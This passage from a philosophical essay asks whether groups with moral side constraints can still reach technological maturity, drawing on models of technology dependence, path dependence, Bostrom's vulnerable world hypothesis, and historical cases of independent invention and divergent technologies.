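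In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams replies that this accusation depends on the person's motive. Someone who refuses out of generosity or loyalty is not self-indulgent, but someone who refuses in order to preserve an image of himself as generous or loyal may be. A utilitarian can have the same fault. A church that forbids altering embryos because it believes the practice wrongs the child is therefore less open to the accusation than one that is protecting its reputation for purity. Both churches lose the same influence by refusing, though their motives affect how we judge them.

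Leaders also make such decisions on behalf of other people. Williams treats politics separately, partly because citizens trust politicians to achieve certain results for them. George can give up his own career for his principles, but a president who refuses a weapon may sacrifice the independence of millions who disagree with her. Some societies may therefore take steps that most of their members would refuse as individuals.

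Another question about complicity is whether people share in a wrong that would have happened without them. Solzhenitsyn's principle suggests that they can. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that nobody can take part in a wrong without making a difference to it. Under this view, whether George is complicit depends partly on what counts as a difference. If only the final outcome counts, and another chemist would have produced the same weapon, George is not complicit. But if his own experiments helped to produce the weapon, he made a difference to how it came about, even though someone else could have done them.

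A group's reason for refusing a step affects which future results. If its members object only to making the outcome worse, they may join in once they are sure others will go ahead. If they object to playing any part, they must stay out, although some might still use results they would have refused to produce.

### Giving up a constraint

A group that expects to lose its influence could also abandon the constraint. Whether its value system would survive the change depends partly on how "value system" is defined. A value system includes what its holders refuse to do, so under a strict definition, a church that drops its ban on altering embryos has adopted a different one. That definition would also count every minor reform as the end of a value system. Danaher notes that people can stay committed to an abstract value, such as justice, while developing new ideas of what it requires, such as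 progressive taxation.

The reason for the change seems to matter more than its size. Suppose the church banned the practice only because it thought altered children would suffer. If decades of evidence showed that they lived longer, healthier lives, the church could lift the ban out of the same concern for children. This resembles Glover's change of mind about animal experiments, which he says involves no loss of integrity. Suppose instead that the church banned the practice as a desecration and still thought it was one, but allowed it because rival churches were growing faster. The church would then be giving up part of what it stood for.

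A society that suspended its ban on altering human genes might plan to restore it once its future was secure. But a rule that people suspend whenever the stakes are high enough is no longer a side constraint, because they are weighing it against other things. Their descendants may also see no reason to bring back the ban if they owe their health to altered genes, and technology may change their values in other ways too.

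The share that the filter removes therefore depends on whether we count communities or the values they started with. In the earlier model, 36% of value systems got through a single route of twenty steps. Suppose that each value system belongs to a separate community, and that half of the blocked communities give up the constraints that block them. Then 68% of communities reach maturity, but only 36% do so with their original values.

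## How technologies require, replace and shut out one another

Premise 2 is that a group that will not give up a constraint cannot find a path that avoids whatever it objects to. Whether this is true depends on how technologies rely on each other, which the earlier model simplified by treating each path as a list of steps.

Dependence, as when a telegraph requires electricity, and substitution, as when transistors replace vacuum tubes, have opposite effects on the number of paths:

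- clear glass *and* lens grinding → telescope
- relays *or* vacuum tubes *or* transistors → switching

A telescope requires both glassmaking and lens grinding, so a society that refuses either cannot build one. Electrical switching can use relays, vacuum tubes or transistors, so a society that refuses the first two can still use the third. Objections are therefore more likely to block a technology that has many requirements, and less likely to block one that has many alternatives. If a value system has an independent 5% chance of refusing each item, about 90% of value systems can have telescopes and 99.99% can have electrical switching.

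Switching is only one part of an electronic computer, however:

- electricity *and* (relays *or* vacuum tubes *or* transistors) → electronic computer

Only about 95% of value systems are compatible with having computers. Adding a thousand more kinds of switch would not raise that figure if they all ran on electricity.

Whether electricity is a requirement depends on how we describe the goal. An electronic computer needs it, but a calculating machine can use gears, as Babbage's does. *Technology Forecasting* recommends breaking a system down by function, counting the ways to perform each function, and looking for a bottleneck that nobody could get round, redefine or overcome by brute force.

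Technologies also interact when one changes what another does. Radio, for example, made telephones mobile. Interaction can make a step acceptable to people who would otherwise refuse it. Someone who objects to coal power only because of its emissions might accept a plant that captures them, though someone who objects to mining would not.

### A chart of past inventions

Étienne Fortier-Dubois has tried to chart these connections for the whole of history. His "historical tech tree", which he describes in the magazine Asterisk, contains over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links between them. He compiled it by hand, mainly from Wikipedia. He linked two inventions when he found that one improved on, applied or resulted from the other, and he usually dated an invention to its first practical version.

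Silk weaving led to looms that read patterns from punch cards, which in turn influenced Babbage's calculating engines. The revolver is similarly linked to the movie camera. In 1874, the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of a Colt handgun to photograph Venus crossing the sun. His device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's movie camera.

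Many of the links between technologies record what influenced an inventor, and a different influence might have led to the same invention. Making a film doesn't require a revolver, for example. A pacifist society with no handguns could have taken the revolving mechanism from somewhere else.

The chart also leaves out many real requirements. Joining 1,550 items takes at least 1,549 links, and the chart has only about 150 more, even though a car alone needs wheels, an engine, fuel and a way of working metal. The lack of a link between two technologies is therefore poor evidence that one can exist without the other. Fortier-Dubois expects that big omissions remain, and says he had been working for months before he noticed that the compass and semiconductors were missing.

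We also can't use the chart to count alternative paths, because it normally shows only the first invention of each technology. Writing, which people invented independently three or four times, is an exception. The chart excludes democracy and business models, so it can't show whether a technology depended on an institution that some people would reject. Fortier-Dubois himself warns that we can't extrapolate from it to the next big technology.

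People may have everything an invention requires and still not make it for a long time. Glassblowing began about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built the first fully mechanical clocks. If the order of inventions is this loose, people have some room to change it.

### Many combinations, perhaps few good ones

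Past inventions are a tiny sample of the possible ones. Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that there are probably very many possible technologies, because inventors combine existing ideas and the number of combinations grows so fast. He calculates in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* that 266 ideas can be combined in about 10^80 ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed categories.

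Clancy thinks that only a small share of these combinations may be useful. If many were, people who objected to one technology could almost always find another. Inventors can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, and they can survey the possibilities far better than biological evolution can. He concludes that history strongly influences the timing, order and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually. If so, people who object to a detail are more likely to find an alternative than people who object to a whole paradigm, such as electrical power.

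Even if good designs are rare, the second-best may be nearly as good as the best. Clancy describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which the productivity of new combinations follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. Half of all combinations improve on a technology with a productivity of zero, but only about one in six improves on a productivity of 1, and fewer than one in 3 million on 5. On the same assumption, the best of 3 million designs would on average be only about 4% more productive than the runner-up. Someone who refused the best design would lose little, provided the runner-up didn't contain the same objectionable part.

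### Inventing circuits by computer

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, simulated the development of technology many times. Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn one set of 1s and 0s into another. The program usually began with one simple component, a NAND gate, and a list of useful functions such as adding or comparing numbers. At each step, it wired together between two and twelve components at random. If the resulting circuit came closer to a listed function than any existing circuit, or did the same job more efficiently, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

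In one version, the program took at most 64,000 steps to produce a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so random wiring alone would almost certainly never have produced it. The program succeeded by making simpler circuits first and building on them.

One of these simpler circuits was a full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of goals, the program failed to produce even a two-digit adder in a million steps. It could still wire a full adder together by chance, but no remaining goal would make it keep one.

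In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur says that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. This suggests that a society could miss a technology it has no objection to, because nobody there wants one of the earlier inventions that lead to it. People with no wish to communicate at a distance, for example, might never develop radar.

Other results suggest that many paths are possible. When Arthur and Polak started with a different gate, similarly complicated circuits evolved. The same simple technologies emerged in different orders in different runs, and Arthur reports that later technologies often had different parts as a result. He compares this to a world in which people discover iron before bronze and make out of iron what we first made out of bronze. But each run left some complicated needs unmet, and these differed from run to run.

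The experiment is better evidence about what people are likely to discover than about what is possible. Engineers don't wire parts together at random, and they can work towards a full adder because they know they will need one. The runs were finite, so a need left unmet at the end of one might have been met later. The circuits were also unusually regular. When Arthur and Polak replaced the useful functions with random ones of similar size, the program often failed to produce the random ones.

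### Eighteen orders out of 120

Biologists have tested every order of a short series of steps. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations that together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. They made all 32 combinations and measured the resistance of each. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance increases at every step in only 18 of them. In the more realistic of the team's two models, half of all evolutionary runs would follow just two of those 18 orders.

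The order matters because the mutations affect each other. One makes a protein better at breaking down the antibiotic but also less stable. Another makes the protein more stable, which has no clear benefit by itself but increases resistance more than twentyfold after the first mutation.

The figure of 18 depends on the rule that every step must bring an improvement. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed the data with looser rules. If steps that leave resistance unchanged are also allowed, 78 of the 120 orders are open. If two mutations can happen at once and mutations can reverse, there are 4,800 open routes, many of them longer or shorter than five steps. But if the unusual steps are rare, evolution seldom follows the extra routes. When neutral steps are 1% as likely as beneficial ones, the chance that two runs follow the same route falls only from 7.8% to 7.4%.

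Evolution can also take detours through mutations that aren't part of the final result. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2016) examined 160,000 variants of another protein. Many direct paths were blocked, but indirect ones made adaptation easier.

These studies bear on technology only by analogy. All 120 orders contain the same five mutations, so they illustrate how much order can matter, but not whether any step could be avoided. Evolution also can't plan ahead, whereas a government can fund a project that loses money for twenty years because it expects a later reward. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, argues that technology develops by recombining existing building blocks and using newly discovered phenomena, a process he considers "not at all Darwinian".

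The analogy is closer for a society with dangerous rivals. Such a society may not survive a step that weakens it for twenty years, even if the next step would more than make up for the loss. Competition can therefore close paths that would be open to a society without such rivals.

### How an early lead shuts out alternatives

Even if people could develop two substitutes equally well, one may shut the other out. W. Brian Arthur showed how in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. Suppose half of all customers get 10 units of benefit from technology A and 8 from technology B, while the other half get the reverse. Each adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its benefit for every later customer, perhaps because spare parts and advice become easier to find. Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and never switch.

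At first, everyone chooses their favourite. But if A has three adopters and B has none, A is worth 8 + 3 = 11 units to someone who prefers B, while B is worth only 10. A has the same one-unit advantage for that person whenever it is three adopters ahead. Once A reaches that lead, everyone therefore chooses it, and its lead keeps growing.

If customers stay with their favourite when the two are tied, the lead behaves like a series of coin tosses that ends when one side is three ahead. This takes nine customers on average. Both technologies are equally likely to win at the start, but if the first two customers prefer A, its chance rises to five in six.

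The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose each earlier adopter of B adds 2 units instead of 1. If the first three customers all prefer A, the fourth still gets more from A, and so does everyone after that. Once A has 100 adopters, the next customer gets at most 110 units from it, but would have got at least 208 from B if those 100 people had chosen B instead.

In this model, a person whose values forbid A can still choose B, but gets only 10 units from it if nobody else has chosen it. An early lead for A therefore increases what that person gives up by refusing it, though B remains possible. According to Sandberg, early technologies may also attract more investment, set the standards that later ones must meet, and shape public attitudes and the law.

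The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David discussed in 1985. Its layout dates from the 1870s, when the typebars of early machines tended to jam. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed from Dvorak's layout paid for retraining the typists within ten days of full-time work.

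Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990, arguing that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. They pointed to a 1956 government study in which typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout had no advantage over QWERTY typists who had extra practice. David continued to defend the importance of history in economics. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, he suggests that economists resist the idea because of their own sunk costs in another way of thinking.

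Both sides accept that QWERTY survived but disagree about whether it was worse than its rivals. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, an early lead may protect a technology only from rivals that are about equally good. People who refuse the standard technology would then have a good chance of displacing it if they could develop something much better.

Robin Cowan's 1990 study of nuclear power traces the lead of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, to the US Navy, which adopted them to drive its submarines. The American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, so it used the same type on land. Subsidies and exports then gave engineers far more experience with light water, and it had a long lead by the time other designs were ready to compete. Cowan argued that it may not have been the best choice. Some rival designs survived, since Canada continued to build heavy-water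 reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones.

### Decades or centuries?

These early leads have lasted a long time by business standards. QWERTY is about 150 years old and has moved from typewriters to phones, even though phones have no typebars to jam. *Momentum*, an essay on the historian Thomas Hughes's theory of large technical systems, describes how Americans built remote suburbs around the car and dismantled public transport, so returning to buses and trolleys is no longer practical. Old stone cities in France, some with street plans many centuries old, have the opposite problem because nobody can rebuild them around wider roads.

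Still, an early lead usually protects a technology only until something much better arrives. Arthur's model exaggerates the benefits of popularity by letting them grow forever. If they stopped at 50 units, a technology worth at most 10 without them could never be worth more than 60, and a new one worth 61 to its first user would displace it. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, one circuit became a common component because it happened to be invented first, but its use declined once cheaper components appeared.

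Technologies would be replaced many times over thousands of years, so lock-in to any one of them seems unlikely to last until technological maturity. The effects of lock-in may last longer. If a technology prevails for only fifty years, but its owners use that time to conquer everyone who refused it, replacing the technology later will not undo the conquest. Whether the winners' values would then last is a separate question.

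### Steps that every path might share

Every path to advanced technology plausibly requires large supplies of dense energy, because a civilisation can hardly have nearly all the attainable control over nature without them. But several technologies can supply that energy, so someone who rejects uranium may accept solar energy. Paths also start from the present, so nobody needs to repeat the coal mining that helped to build modern industry. Only people who object to anyone having so much power have no acceptable alternative, because they object to technological maturity itself.

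Computation is similar. A mature civilisation presumably needs to process a lot of information, but it can probably do so with many different components, and few value systems forbid calculation itself. A group that is willing to use computers may still fail to get them because somebody else controls the supply. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China in 2018, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. Nielsen thinks it might take rivals well over a decade to catch up.

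Advanced AI is harder to judge. In a 2002 passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom says the dangers of superintelligence are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". If the completion conjecture is true, a mature civilisation will be able to build a superintelligence, though it might choose not to. It is unclear whether a civilisation could reach maturity without one.

Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers find it harder to sort through possible combinations of ideas as the number grows, so progress slows but never stops. If the real world is like that, refusing AI would delay people, possibly for a very long time, but would not stop them from advancing. Agrawal and his colleagues also doubt that AI could keep up with the growing number of combinations forever.

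Bostrom also mentions uploading, or copying human minds into computers, as a possible substitute path to superintelligence. This might satisfy someone who wants the most powerful minds to be human in origin, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to putting minds in machines at all.

### The vulnerable world

Global powers of prevention would exclude more familiar values. Bostrom illustrates his vulnerable world hypothesis by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one so far by luck rather than careful policy. To escape the devastation that the hypothesis predicts, civilisation would have to leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments have little ability to prevent crimes in advance or to solve global problems together.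 People's motives in this condition also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

The world's population is so large that even rare attackers would be hard to stop. If anyone could build a weapon in their kitchen that would destroy a city, and one person in a million wanted to use it, a world of eight billion would have 8,000 such people. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed. To prevent every attack, a government might have to watch almost everyone almost all the time. Bostrom imagines making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones.

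Someone who thinks governments must never spy on people without grounds for suspicion could not accept this, whatever the danger. Other black balls might require a strong world government. For example, each country might gain by doing something that is harmless on a small scale but disastrous if every country does it. A world government that prevented this might not need to spy on individuals, but nationalists would refuse to submit to it.

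Bostrom regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question. Even if it is true, intrusive policing is a step that all paths share only if nothing else would work. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes two other measures, which he offers as additions to Bostrom's rather than a refutation. One is to oppose totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalises many of the people who want to destroy civilisation, and so reduce their number. The other is to map possible technologies in advance, identify the "black balls" that would destroy civilisation, and avoid developing them.

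Ćirković compares the map of technology to a good mechanic's understanding of a car. The mechanic knows which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail, without knowing every detail of every part. Ćirković thinks we can map technology because engineers develop it through steps that they can explain, usually in terms of existing or closely related technologies. To critics who say the task is too complex, he replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as Orville Wright was when he said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that such mistakes don't prove the map is possible, but he thinks the burden of proof lies with the sceptics.

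The number of possible combinations is a serious difficulty for this proposal, although a map would need to cover only the dangerous regions. Deciding what to do with the map is a bigger problem. If it showed a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen, somebody would still have to stop people from making it, and the map might reveal how to make it. The completion conjecture implies that a capability will eventually leave the urn unless research effectively ceases. Sandberg thinks this danger is a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true. But stopping it permanently might require the same policing that the map was supposed to make unnecessary.

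The map would be more useful if it gave people time to prepare a defence. With a defence ready, they might not need to watch everyone, even after the dangerous technology arrived.

### Changing the order

Sandberg calls this strategy differential technology development. It means changing when technologies arrive, so that the ones that reduce a risk come before the ones that create it. This is sometimes possible, as in his example of vaccines before ocean voyages. Inoculation against smallpox and long-range ships didn't depend on each other, so either could have come first. Chinese sources document inoculation in 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older.

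People can speed up protective technologies, which make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it, or replace it. Sandberg suggests that the earliest attempt to do this may have been in China's Warring States era, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare. They helped cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical.

The same approach might keep a path open to people who refuse intrusive policing. If cheap sensors, vaccines and drugs could contain any engineered disease before the tools to make one became common, governments would have much less reason to monitor everyone who owned the tools. If the tools came first, mass surveillance might be the only way to survive until the defences were ready. Both sequences would lead to the same medical technologies, but only the second would exclude people with a side constraint against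 surveillance.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen points out that a missile shield looks defensive, but a country with one may be more willing to strike first. A vaccine can also help an attacker who keeps it from the victims. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce many risks, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. A government that followed Bostrom's list might develop surveillance early, and so hasten the step that the strategy could have made unnecessary.

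Nielsen also observes that differential technology development assumes that more technology is the solution to the problems technology causes, which gives more power to people who favour technical solutions. Developing vaccines and sensors first may benefit a libertarian who objects only to surveillance, but no change in the order helps a primitivist who objects to the vaccines, the sensors and the laboratories that make them.

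## Whether separate societies found the same technologies

History offers a partial test of premise 2. If peoples who had no contact kept arriving at the same technologies, workable alternatives are probably scarce, and someone who objects to one technology will often have nothing to use instead. Objectors are more likely to have an alternative if those peoples met the same needs in different ways. The test is indirect because it uses past technologies, while the paths to technological maturity start from the present.

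### Two hemispheres

The best natural experiment is the separation of the Americas from the rest of the world. People crossed from Asia more than 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed, and the sea later flooded the land behind them. Apart from a brief Norse settlement and perhaps a few Polynesian landings, the two hemispheres then had no contact until 1492. Archaeologists still argue about the exact dates, but these are roughly right:

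| | Old World | New World |
|---|---|---|
| First crops | Near East, about 9000 BC | Mexico, about 8000 BC |
| First states | Mesopotamia, about 3500 BC | Southern Mexico, about 300 BC |
| First writing | Mesopotamia, about 3200 BC | Southern Mexico, by about 400 BC |

In each hemisphere, roughly six to eight thousand years passed between the first crops and the first writing. Farming also began separately in China, New Guinea, the Andes and eastern North America. All of these starts came within the last 12,000 years, though our species is about 300,000 years old. The most likely reason is that the climate became warmer and steadier after the last ice age. People with very different gods and customs then took up farming on several continents, so a religion that forbade it could hardly have prevented it everywhere.

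In an essay for the company Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem that societies face. They cite similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Both societies irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, wore dyed cotton, used currency and built in stone. Both had a monarch, hereditary nobles, tax officials and a standing army.

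They also list the concept of zero, but the Spanish didn't invent it. Zero came to Europe from India by way of Arab mathematicians, just as paper came from China. Spain had access to ideas from most of the Old World, so the comparison is between two hemispheres, and the similarities don't each count as an independent test. The first Americans also brought fire, stone tools and dogs, and they had the same hands and brains as everyone else. Some of the similarities may therefore be due to what people are like rather than to a shortage of workable technologies.

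Smaller separate societies developed differently. New Guineans were farming about 7,000 years ago but had no states or writing when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians managed land with fire and in some places built stone channels to trap eels, but most never depended on crops. A determinist could answer that these populations were small and needed more time.

### Inventors who coincide

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They suggested, in a question that Kelly (2010) quotes in *What Technology Wants*, that the railroad and electric motors made the electric railroad inevitable. Kelly adds that if such coincidences show that inventions are inevitable, inventors are like conduits for something that was going to arrive anyway. The psychologist Dean Simonton later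 combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with others to study 1,546 cases.

Different people have sometimes arrived at the same invention at nearly the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's application for a telephone patent was the fifth filing of the day, and Elisha Gray's notice of an almost identical design was the thirty-ninth.

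The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber. In only about a fifth of them were the discoverers within a year of each other, and in about a third they were at least ten years apart. Merton still thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

Even if inventors often make the same discovery independently, they may be missing a great deal. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two or more people reach for the same apple in 264 cases, one person reaches for each of another 368 apples, and nobody reaches for the remaining 368. So more than one person finds about 42% of the apples that are found at all, even though more than a third are never found. Merton's counts of actual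 discoveries show a similar pattern. He found 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three, a ratio of 3.5 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the apples.

This only slightly weakens Bostrom's completion conjecture. If another 1,000 people tried in each generation, fewer than 1% of the apples would remain untouched after five generations. But the order in which people found them would depend on luck, whereas Mechanize claims that the order is roughly fixed.

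Inventors also arrive at the same inventions because they know the same things. In *Technology as a Search Problem* (Construction Physics), Brian Potter describes invention as a search through a vast space of possible designs, where each bit of information rules out half of those remaining. Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry and could use the same kind of electric generators, so most of the search was already done when they started.

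Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that a given body of knowledge leads people to the same next step. It is much weaker evidence about what people with different knowledge would do, because the inventors usually belonged to one scientific community. It also shows that one inventor's refusal to develop a technology may achieve little. If Hall had thought it wrong to smelt aluminium, Héroult would still have supplied the method in the same year.

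### Empires without writing, roads without wheels

Premodern societies are a better place to look for alternatives, since many had little or no contact with each other. Matthijs Maas has collected surprising cases in a series of essays, and in *No True Scotland* he considers how much weight they deserve. One case is Cahokia, a city near present-day St Louis that flourished around AD 1100. Its people developed a complex, hierarchical society and dominated their region without writing.

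Rulers of an empire may need some way to keep records, but they don't need writing. The Inca governed an empire of perhaps ten million people using records kept on knotted cords called khipu. According to *Trade and Technology*, a section of a history textbook, the colours of the strings and the type, order and position of the knots recorded information about population, the economy and politics.

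A substitute for writing, such as khipu, would matter to people who objected to writing. Julius Caesar reported that the Druids of Gaul thought it wrong to write down their sacred teachings, though they used Greek letters for other business. A society that banned all writing could still have governed a large territory using knotted cords. It is much less clear whether it could have developed calculus with them, because scholars are still trying to work out what khipu could express.

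People who had writing didn't always keep using it, either. The archaeologist Gary Feinman gives the example of the Classic Maya, who had developed an elaborate script (Field Museum, 2022). He also thinks that the more collectively organised states in Mesoamerica, whose writing was less complex, tended to last longer. He sees the adoption of technology as a social process.

Mesoamericans put wheels on small figures, which may have been toys, but apparently never used wheels for transport or pottery. Mechanize includes the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently, but in the New World this seems to be true only of the wheels on these figures. Some historians attribute the absence of wheeled transport to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can push a cart or a wheelbarrow. The Maya also had suitable roads, including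 a limestone causeway from Cobá that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles.

Maas also mentions the stick charts of Pacific navigators. He calls them Polynesian, though the surviving examples come from the Marshall Islands, in Micronesia. The makers tied sticks together to show how islands bend the ocean swells. Navigators memorised the pattern before setting out, so they could cross open water without a compass or a paper map.

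States weren't necessary for large construction projects. Around 2400 BC, Neolithic people in southern England built Silbury Hill, an artificial mound about as large as the smallest of the three main pyramids at Giza, though only a tenth the size of the largest. The archaeologist Richard Atkinson estimated in 1974 that building it took at least as large a share of the society's output as the space programme then took of America's. Maas also cites large stone walls that hunter-gatherers in France built to trap fish.

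These projects are mildly encouraging for people who object to permanent rulers, but no society has yet industrialised without a state. A finished mound needs little attention, while a railway or an electricity grid needs constant maintenance and cooperation among millions of strangers.

### Do these cases count?

Maas rejects three reasons a determinist might give for ignoring the historical cases: that such differences are trivial, that they are the product of local materials, or that they are dead ends. Differences in pottery styles might be trivial, but differences in writing and the wheel hardly are, since determinists themselves treat both as landmarks of progress.

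Materials do explain some differences. As Mechanize points out, Mesopotamians wrote on clay, Egyptians on papyrus and the Chinese on strips of bamboo. If local resources always determined the choice, having several possible methods would be little help to people who objected to the only one their region allowed. But Mesoamericans evidently had the materials to make small wheels, and wood for larger ones.

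It is harder to tell whether a technology was a dead end, because a conquest may have stopped its development early. We don't know of any society that developed modern physics with khipu. But the Spanish conquered the Inca only about a century after the Inca empire began to expand, so the Inca had little time to show where their methods could lead.

A determinist could also say that these were not truly technological civilisations. Maas calls this the "no true Scotland" argument, after the fallacy of dismissing any exception to a claim about Scotsmen as no true Scotsman. He asks what definition would justify leaving these societies out. If we define a civilisation as a society with stone monuments, roads and an army, then every civilisation will have those things, and the similarity is not evidence of convergence.

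Judging societies by whether they produced great and lasting art favours those that built in stone. In the second century AD, the Kushans built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that may have been 400 to 700 feet tall. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and eventually nothing was left. In the early 1540s, the priest Gaspar de Carvajal travelled down the Amazon with a Spanish expedition and described wooden cities that stretched for many miles. Other Europeans dismissed his account, and Old World diseases killed most of the people he had seen. Archaeologists have only recently found evidence that large, complex societies did live there.

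These losses bias the evidence. Archaeologists mostly find the remains of societies that used stone, clay and metal, and those societies may have been more alike than societies in general.

Other definitions are no better. Maas is sympathetic to a moral test, which would count only societies that served their people well, but it would leave out the technologies of many oppressive states. A test of resilience would also exclude some famous civilisations. Maas cites the Bronze Age kingdoms that fell to the Sea Peoples, who lacked the kingdoms' technology. He concludes that historians should include surprising cases by default, then weigh each on its merits.

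### The Industrial Revolution happened once

A determinist can accept all of this and still point out that only Britain industrialised without another society to copy. It did so in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and everyone else could learn from British machines or at least from the news that they worked. Perhaps there were many ways to run a premodern empire but only one way to reach steam power, in which case any society would have had to take the same steps to get there.

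Historians disagree about what the route required. Maas points out that the range of societies that could have industrialised depends on which explanation we accept:

| Main cause of industrialisation | Earlier steps it makes necessary | Societies that could have industrialised |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, accessible coal or peat | Mining | Those with the right geology |
| A large or dense population | Probably farming | Farming societies, but perhaps not those that lived by fishing |
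| Manufacturing skills | Cast iron, mechanical linkages, standard parts | Those that had developed the whole set |
| Exchange of ideas through print | The printing press and whatever it requires | Those able to develop printing |
| A culture of improvement | Few particular technologies | Those that encouraged people to improve on existing methods |

An explanation of industrialization that allows many technological routes may still exclude many values. If coal was decisive, geology mostly determined which societies could industrialize, and a society's religion hardly mattered as long as its people were willing to mine. If a culture of improvement was decisive, few particular machines were necessary, but a society that thought it impious to improve on its ancestors' methods could not have industrialized.

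The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, defends an explanation of the second kind. According to a summary by Anton Howes, which Drago quotes, Mokyr attributes modern growth to ideas, scientific societies and the accumulation of useful knowledge in Britain, whereas most people think first of coal or conquest.

Advanced technology may also have required several causes to come together during a long period without civil war or invasion. Maas thinks that, if so, many societies might have been on workable routes to it, and most were unlucky. War would then be a major reason most societies didn't get there, whatever people's values were.

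These requirements applied to the first society to industrialise, but later ones could avoid some of them. Japan after 1868 and the Soviet Union after 1928 industrialised under political systems very different from Britain's, partly by importing machines and hiring foreign engineers. A society can therefore use a technology that its values would have made it unlikely to invent.

The economist Robert Heilbroner suggested another reason to treat modern technology differently. He thought technical change became more predictable once capitalism guided it with an "economic force field", so we can explain the path of technology in nineteenth-century America better than in ancient China or Rome. The historian Peter Perdue replied that agrarian societies were hardly static. Maas adds that slower change may even make them easier to study, because historians can see the effects of one invention before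 the next arrives.

If Heilbroner is right, premise 2 depends partly on premise 3, because competition leaves fewer paths open today than in the past.

### What one case can show

Britain's success shows that at least one route to industry existed, but it doesn't show that no other route would have worked, because British machines, ships and ideas soon spread so widely that no other society could industrialise independently.

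Suppose ten societies were each following a different workable route to industrialisation, and each would have industrialised at a random date within the same 5,000 years. Suppose also that the first to succeed would spread its technology everywhere within 200 years. The chance that no other society would industrialise independently in that time is (1 − 200/5,000)^10, or about 66%. If only one of the ten routes worked, the chance would be 100%. A single independent case therefore favours the one-route theory by only about three to two.

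These numbers are invented, and the result would change if the societies were likely to finish close together. But a single winner is roughly what we should expect whether many societies are advancing slowly or only one is able to finish.

The late date of the Industrial Revolution is more informative. States had existed for about 5,000 years before any industrialised, though Maas thinks some had come remarkably close. There were therefore probably no quick and easy routes that most states would find, but there could still have been several difficult ones.

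### Discovered or forged?

Mechanize argues that people discover the tech tree rather than create it, and it applies this view of history to the present. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from flowing into a valley. They conclude that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. Mechanize's business is automating work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

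In his reply, which the Cosmos Institute published on 28 October 2025, Drago argues that if Mechanize really thought its goal was inevitable, it wouldn't need to recruit anyone. This is a little unfair, because people can consider an outcome certain and still want it sooner. Drago has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person, in the hope of keeping people economically useful.

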